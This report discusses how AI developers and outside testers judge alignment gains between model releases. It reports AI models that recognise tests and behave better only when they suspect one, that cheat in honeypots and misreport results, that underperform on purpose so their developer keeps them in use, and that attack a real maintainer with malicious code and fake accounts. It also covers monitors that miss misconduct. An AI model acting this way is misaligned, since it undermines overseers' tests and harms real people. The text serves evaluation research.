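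An audit's failure to find a planted tendency is easier to interpret than its success. If an audit misses a crudely planted tendency, its results give little reason to rule out a natural one of the same kind. *AuditBench* and the saboteur trial are most useful for exposing such weaknesses and for comparing auditing methods. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) found that when someone had prepared the model for the auditors' method, the auditors often reached wrong conclusions but were no less confident.

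A developer could make its audits more credible by planting tendencies in copies of the release itself and publishing how many the auditors found. It could also inflate that number by planting them through training on documents, which tends to make them easier to find. The trial should therefore cover several training methods, and the developer should report the worst result along with the average. The trial should also include unaltered copies, to expose auditors who report a planted tendency in every model.

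## Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Many commercial models recognise tests without being trained to, and newer ones tend to do it more often. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes a better test score hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. A release that scores better and also recognises more tests may have improved, or it may only have become better at noticing when to be careful.

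### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced this problem in September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it called its most aligned model so far. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 took far fewer covert actions (harmful steps that a model hides from the people it works for) than earlier models. But 58% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that it might be in a test, up from the 22% that Longterm Wiki lists for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could not tell whether the model took fewer covert actions because it had become more honest or because it had become better at recognising tests.

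According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers saw nothing malicious in this, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching. Even if they're right, that doesn't tell us how the model behaves when nobody is watching.

Because Anthropic had the weights, its researchers could look for patterns in the activations that were stronger when Sonnet 4.5 faced an artificial scenario, including features that responded to fake or suspicious content. They then repeated tests of misconduct while suppressing these patterns. With some of them suppressed, the model misbehaved more often. But Anthropic's system card reports that Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than earlier Claude models, so recognition of tests did not explain the whole improvement.

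Suppression is a crude method, though, because a pattern that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice a fraudulent email. Removing it could make the model careless as well as unaware that it is being tested. Suppressing random patterns of the same strength would show how much harm the procedure does by itself. Suppressing the same patterns in the older model would make the comparison between releases fairer.

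A null result is ambiguous too. When Anthropic tried suppression on a later Claude model, the model mentioned tests less but misbehaved about as often as before. Perhaps its behaviour no longer depended on recognising tests, or perhaps the suppression made it mention tests less without making it any worse at recognising them.

Training a model against misconduct can also increase its recognition of tests. After researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to deceive, its covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while its remarks about tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, according to Longterm Wiki. Even if every run with such a remark would otherwise have included a covert action, recognition in those runs would account for only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop. Recognition that the model did not mention could account for more.

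In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that early in the process the researchers removed training examples that mentioned tests, but the model still mentioned tests more as training went on. Hobbhahn expects the same at any company that trains models with reinforcement learning.

### Counting how often a model recognises a test

A tester can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, or ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for. The two methods can give very different answers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put Claude Mythos 5 through simulated hacking exercises that secretly tested its alignment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it identified this purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked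 afterwards. The 2% figure leaves out anything the model did not write down, and the 45% figure may be too high because the question invites the model to guess.

A change in a model's phrasing can also look like a change in how well it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview commented about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 that it was being tested. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently.

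Anthropic also uses internal measurements for its recent models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

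The main criticism in cheema's post is that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The model could have chosen to turn down a bribe, to remark that the scenario looked staged, or to go along with something harmful because nobody could get hurt. Only the first would make the model seem better behaved than it is.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of all transcripts, but never in the 43% where recognition shaped a choice. It then misbehaves in 2/57, or 3.5%, of the others. If it would have misbehaved just as often in the recognised tests had it not recognised them, its overall rate without recognition would also be 3.5%. But the recognised tests may be the most extreme ones, where a model that didn't suspect a test might do much worse. Separate misconduct rates for the two groups would be a useful start, but would not settle the matter.

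The 43% is uncertain because the judge has to connect an internal reading to a choice. Karvonen and colleagues found that the output of the tool they checked rarely included an explicit link of this kind.

### Adding one sentence to the prompt

A tester without the weights can tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes doing this with two versions of Claude Fable in a honeypot, a trap that gives the model an easy way to cheat. In half the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

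| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Improvement between versions | 23 points | 46 points | |

A tester whose prompts happened to hint at a benchmark would therefore have reported an improvement twice as large. Even the 23-point improvement may be an overestimate, because the trap was obvious and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test without any hint.

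The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It covered one environment, which was quite unlike ordinary work, and used the cue that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. After a reader commented, peralice dropped the original title, which had called the model very paranoid.

On a wider set of honeypots in the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and Opus 5.5, the next best model, in about 30%. In some flagged runs that first looked like grading errors, Fable had misdescribed its own solutions, reporting numbers that differed from those in its code. It also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is confined to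 recognisable traps. On this limited evidence, much of the improvement fits the fourth explanation, that behaviour changed only during tests.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, which mentioned being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios classic honeypots, but it still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that its developer would keep it in use.

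OpenAI has found that tests can even make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose.

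Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Saying that the agent was under evaluation had no significant effect on the scores, but naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one moved them substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added sentence described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour.

This is another way a release can seem better without any change in ordinary use. Suppose two releases both respect restrictions in 90% of real tasks. In tests, the older one often assumes it has to finish the task whatever happens, and respects the restrictions only 70% of the time. The newer one correctly guesses the test's purpose and scores 90%. The score rises by 20 points even though users see no difference.

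Testers can check for this by running every scenario several times, with different cues about its purpose and with no cue. Counting the model's remarks about being tested is a poor substitute. In about 32,000 runs on six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found that cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of testing in the model's reasoning did. No single added phrase had a statistically reliable effect, so varying one phrase may not be enough.

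### Why newer Claude models stopped attacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have explained the same improvement differently. It concerns Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested on hacking exercises in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer never did.

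During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI distinguish this belief from evaluation awareness. A model has less reason to hold back if it thinks its targets are fake, but more reason if it thinks someone is examining its conduct.

To find out how much the mistaken belief mattered, the researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from the notes the model had made before submitting the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the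 attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model's errors always favoured continuing. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Correcting the model's beliefs in conversation would therefore not have let anyone predict what it did at work.

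The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
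| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 made about 300 attempts in 500 runs and Mythos 5.1 made 1 in 300, a difference far too large to be chance. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI replies that it cannot rule out recognition of the test, since the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. These positions are compatible, because both allow for training to explain only part of the difference.

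The models' stated reasons give Anthropic's explanation some support. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly said it held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable version might carry it out. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself. However, a model that suspects it is in an alignment test may also give the reasons it thinks the testers want.

The size of the fall also makes recognition an unlikely explanation on its own. If Mythos 5.1 were as ready to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it did not recognise a test, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The attack rate in runs where the model voiced no suspicion of being tested would be a useful first check. Repeating the tests with the newer model's internal representations of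 testing suppressed would be a stronger check, which Anthropic could do itself.

Whatever caused the improvement, other results suggest it is less complete than one would infer from the 0.3% figure alone. In the replay of the original incident, where an attack was already under way, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 often continued it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in simulations run by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much less likely to start an attack but only somewhat less likely to continue one, and a tester who used only the new scenarios would have overestimated the change.

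### Tests that resemble real work

The most direct remedy is a test that the model cannot recognise. UK AISI built a program on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than with Petri alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably tell the simulated sessions from AISI staff's own use of Claude Code.

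This is good evidence of realism for those models and scenarios, but a newer model may notice something older ones missed. In later tests, UK AISI gave models sabotage attempts already in progress. Mythos Preview actively continued them 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. AISI still lists growing evaluation awareness as a limitation, so even a score of zero on a fairly realistic test does not show why the model behaved well.

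Small edits to a test may do little to stop models from recognising it. Longterm Wiki describes experiments by Igor Ivanov in which models put the probability that typical deception tests were tests at 0.90 to 0.98, and rewriting the tests lowered this only to between 0.80 and 0.90. It also describes work that found a sharp divide, with unrealistic scenarios scoring 0.7 to 0.9 and realistic ones 0.1 to 0.3. If there is such a divide, a tester could remove several giveaways and see almost no effect until the last one is gone. Ivanov has since published tests that models could not distinguish from real use.

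Tests of serious misconduct are the hardest to disguise. A coding agent rarely has a chance to blackmail someone during ordinary work, so a scenario that offers one will stand out however realistic its files and emails are. Replaying real tasks avoids invented details, but the tester still has to simulate everything that happens after the new model departs from the record. In AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of the main results. In the new scenarios, it said in 89% of runs that its tools' outputs were fabricated.

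Ivanov argues that it does not matter much if models suspect tests everywhere, as long as they cannot tell tests from real use. The argument holds if suspicion makes a model careful. The Mythos 5 incident gives reason to doubt this, because a model that thought it was in a simulation harmed, or tried to harm, real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model voiced such beliefs in real internal use. They recommend counting misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

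Developers could also keep models from learning about tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of particular tests and training environments from the pre-training data. Cam acknowledges that the case rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments, with experiments under way. Filtering would not stop a model from noticing unrealistic details in the test itself, such as a company whose only employee answers every email within a second.

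### Reading unspoken suspicion

If a model recognises a test without mentioning it, its activations may still reveal this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models to put activations into words:

1. Both start as copies of the model under study, and learn the basics of the task from summaries of text.
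2. The first receives an activation and writes a short description.
3. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and trains the second to reconstruct better.

The researchers measure accuracy by dividing the average squared error by the variance of the activations and subtracting the result from 1. Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount, which could include the model's faint suspicion that it is being tested.

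One experiment shows that the descriptions are somewhat connected to what a model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the couplet in line with the edit about half the time.

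In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no independent record of what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the descriptions varied as expected. Suspicion appeared in them more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic.

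The descriptions can also be wrong. A description of a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so an auditor should not rely on a single mention of a test. Even a correct description would not show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To show that, the tester has to remove the suspicion, by rewriting the scenario or suppressing the representation, and see whether the behaviour changes. The same result from both methods is much more convincing than a result from either alone, because rewriting does not damage the model and suppression does not alter the task.

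### Watching the model in real use

Real use doesn't have the features of a designed test, and some problems appear only there. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Hsu and Arnesen describe how OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. If two releases showed a similar gap, that would be some evidence that a better test score reflects better behaviour in real use.

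Comparing releases in real use is also difficult. Users may give a more capable model harder tasks and more freedom, so it could cause more incidents even if it were more careful. A fair comparison needs similar tasks and permissions, and serious misconduct may be too rare to measure reliably. Developers also usually get this evidence only after they have decided to release the model, at least internally.

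Monitors can also miss misconduct. They are often language models that read an agent's actions and reasoning, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. A new release that reasons more persuasively could therefore produce fewer alarms without behaving any better. Developers can guard against this by having people review a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm, and check records of what the agent did, such as accounts it created or code it published, before reading its explanations.

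## Outside testers, their access and what developers can arrange

A developer that samples its own sessions still decides how many to read and what to publish. Outside testers can check those decisions, and preparing to share material with them sometimes reveals what the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff then gathered transcripts to share with METR, came across a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth case in it. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

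Outsiders also catch errors in a developer's reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

Testers can write questions the developer has never seen and so cannot have trained on. Under contract, they can also test versions of a model that the public can't use. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, so no filter hid what the model itself was inclined to do. Because the institute published its own account, readers could see that it and Anthropic gave different explanations for the better behaviour of newer models.

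### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its other three models were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70% of the time in one test, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes.

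Neither company had much chance to train its models on the other's tests, which makes these results more credible than those a developer gets on its own tests. But a test that Anthropic refined against Claude may be better at provoking Claude's faults than GPT's. The exchange also compared the companies' models at only one point in time, so the companies would have had to repeat the same tests on the next versions to find out whether a new release had changed.

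### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

A favourable outside verdict can leave a lot open, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) illustrates. The three METR researchers tested no models. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, and judged whether the report's argument held up.

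Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage anyway. The second claim rests partly on the company's own alignment assessment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

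Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

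An argument that a model is low-risk because its capabilities are limited provides very little evidence about its dispositions. Suppose a model with bad intentions would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, because it usually lacks the skill. If the chance that the model has such intentions is 1%, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000. If a new release raises that chance to 20%, the overall risk is 1 in 5,000. A reviewer might call both risks low even though the second model is twenty times as likely to have bad intentions, so a finding that the risk is still low does not show that the model is unchanged. The argument also gets weaker with each more capable release.

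METR had reached similar verdicts before. In its review of the February report on automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this and relied partly on its own tests of the model. In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR worried that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

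METR had much more access for another review of the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review covered the automation of research, so it doesn't show what the same access would reveal about a model's honesty.

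### When outsiders test something other than the released product

A thorough outside test can be run on a model that customers never use. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed much of this to the checkpoint's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, and said that later training had largely fixed the problem. That may well be right, but the evidence for the fix came from Anthropic's own tests. Anyone who compared Apollo's findings with a test of the next Claude release would also have credited the new model with improvements made to Opus 4 before its launch.

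A developer can also submit a specially tuned variant. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), where it ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the leaderboard added it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that a handful of companies could test several variants and withdraw scores they did not like.

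Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such scores will be about 20 points above the true value on average, because the expected maximum of 27 draws from a normal distribution is about two standard deviations above the mean. Testing the chosen variant again on new votes would remove this bias, but the variant may still differ from the product.

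Filters can cause a mismatch even when outsiders test the right weights. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that could weaken its answers about AI development, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor raised this objection to it in June 2026. Claude Mythos has the same weights, but few outsiders could use it for testing instead.

Even when testers have the right model, its behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Preliminary tests found no new kinds of serious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence about its alignment. Better tests would have taken too long, so Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published this in the system card. Readers could have assumed that nobody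 had looked if Anthropic had left the test out, or that the result was good if it had reported only that Apollo found no new kinds of serious misbehaviour.

### Audits that the provider can see coming

In all these cases, the tester at least received honest answers from whatever it was testing. But a provider could also treat the tester differently from everyone else. An auditor sees only the answers to its own questions, and these are equally consistent with every possible system that would give them, however that system answers other questions. If the provider knows which requests come from the auditor, it can answer them with a careful model and send everyone else to a flattering one. Even a million more questions from the same account would not expose this.

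Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to reduce pollution only when they detected the conditions of an official emissions test. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

A finite audit can support a general conclusion if its questions are a random sample of real use and the provider can't tell them apart from other requests. Suppose 300 such questions produce no bad answers. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. If the provider recognised half of the questions, only the other 150 count, and the auditor can be equally confident only that the rate is below 2%. The auditor usually won't know how many the provider recognised.

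A tester can check for special treatment by sending the same questions from a known auditor's account and from ordinary accounts. In an invented example, a tester submits the same 400 flawed business plans three times. The first submission goes through the auditor's registered account, and the second and third each go through 40 ordinary accounts, with ten plans per account.

| Where the plans came from | Plans approved | Approval rate |
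|---|---|---|
| Auditor's registered account | 120 of 400 | 30% |
| First group of ordinary accounts | 168 of 400 | 42% |
| Second group of ordinary accounts | 160 of 400 | 40% |

The auditor's account and the first ordinary group differ by 12 points. The standard error of this gap is √(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.42 × 0.58/400), or about 3.4 points, so the gap is about 3.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 2,000 attempts. The two ordinary groups, which serve as a null test, differ by only 2 points, or 0.6 standard errors. With 100 plans per group instead of 400, the same 12-point gap would be 1.8 standard errors and not statistically significant.

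Even the larger test doesn't prove that the provider was favouring the auditor, because companies often try out a new version on a fraction of accounts. If 10% of accounts were in a trial of a less flattering model, the auditor's account would have a 10% chance of being one of them, however many plans it submitted. The 400 answers are therefore one observation of how the provider treats registered auditors, much as Facchini's thousands of calls contained only six French names. Five registered accounts that all showed the same gap would be far stronger evidence, since independent assignment would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of putting all five in the trial.

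Finding no gap is also inconclusive, because the provider may recognise the questions instead of the account and give every group the careful model. The tester should therefore include new questions like those ordinary customers ask.

### Making special treatment harder

Unannounced testing is the most direct remedy, and it takes little effort with a public chatbot. It works less well for agents, because elaborate simulated workplaces are easy to spot whatever account they come from. It cannot work before a release, because the developer has to hand over the model and so knows who is using it. After the launch, however, testers can repeat part of a pre-release test from ordinary accounts, which would also reveal a mismatch between the tested and released checkpoints.

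Fresh questions protect against training on the test, but a tester who keeps all of them secret is hard to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model host Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A tester can keep some of the protection and still allow some checking by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves once they are no longer needed. Anyone can then confirm that the tester did not swap questions after seeing the answers. An agreement that the developer won't store the questions or train on them also helps, although the tester usually has to trust the developer to keep it.

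A model also needs retesting when it changes. Retesting at regular intervals misses changes between test dates, while testing at each release misses unannounced changes to the deployment layer. METR (2026) favours periodic reviews of a whole company over one-off tests at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Such reviews can cover models that are never released to the public. For a deployed model, outsiders could also run a cheap daily test for any change in its answers, and start a full investigation when the test detects one.

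Attestation would let people check that the model they are using is the one that the auditor tested. It could work as follows:

1. The auditor tests a fixed package containing the weights, system prompt, filters and settings, and publishes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the package does.
2. The provider runs the service on chips with a secure mode. The chip computes the fingerprint of whatever it has loaded and signs it with a key that the provider cannot copy.
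3. Users check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the auditor's.

Attestation would catch a different checkpoint or a tuned variant, provided ordinary users do the checking. Otherwise, a provider could run the attested package for auditors and something else for everyone else. If the fingerprint covers only the weights, the system prompt can still change unnoticed, but if it covers everything, even a harmless correction to a filter makes the audit out of date. Attestation also can't show that the package behaves well, because a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them keeps the same fingerprint.

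### Who decides what the public reads

None of this helps the public much if the developer controls the tester's report. Anthropic's terms differed considerably between three of METR's projects in autumn 2026. The first was an unpaid pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It measured the model's ability to do AI research, so it could not have shown whether the model had become more honest. The second was the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and the third was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

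| Project | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of API access with visible reasoning, company scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions |
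| Research acceleration, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Of the three projects, the one with the deepest access produced the report that outsiders can check least. Three projects on different subjects are too few to establish a general pattern, and the redactions may partly reflect the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are unusually useful to competitors. METR could disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. But it noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge between them without seeing that evidence.

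Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that transparency currently matters more than verification, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators were competent. The argument applies well to changes in disposition. A claim that a model is "less sycophantic than its predecessor" is hard to assess without the questions, the settings and both versions' answers.

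Jurkovic and colleagues took on their review before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes, the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

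Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks such an arrangement cannot work. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the hardest to answer. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which offers some reassurance about its independence. But the public cannot see whether METR would have been harsher without those ties, and a second evaluator with different ties would be a better safeguard than METR's assurances.

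### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on both changed models and outside testing. Developers that sign it agree to update their report to the AI Office when a change undermines their earlier safety case, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. They should also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They should have independent outside evaluators test these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones.

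Under the code, developers should give suitable outside researchers free access after release, including to the model's reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against researchers who test in good faith, which is useful for unannounced testing. But the code covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, so a release that only makes the model more flattering would probably not require a new report.

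California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require developers to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach.

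Much of outside testers' access depends on companies' promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but access can still vary between releases. The UK AI Security Institute uncovered some of the most serious known misconduct by a Claude model, and eWeek later reported that Anthropic had kept its latest model out of the institute's pre-release testing.
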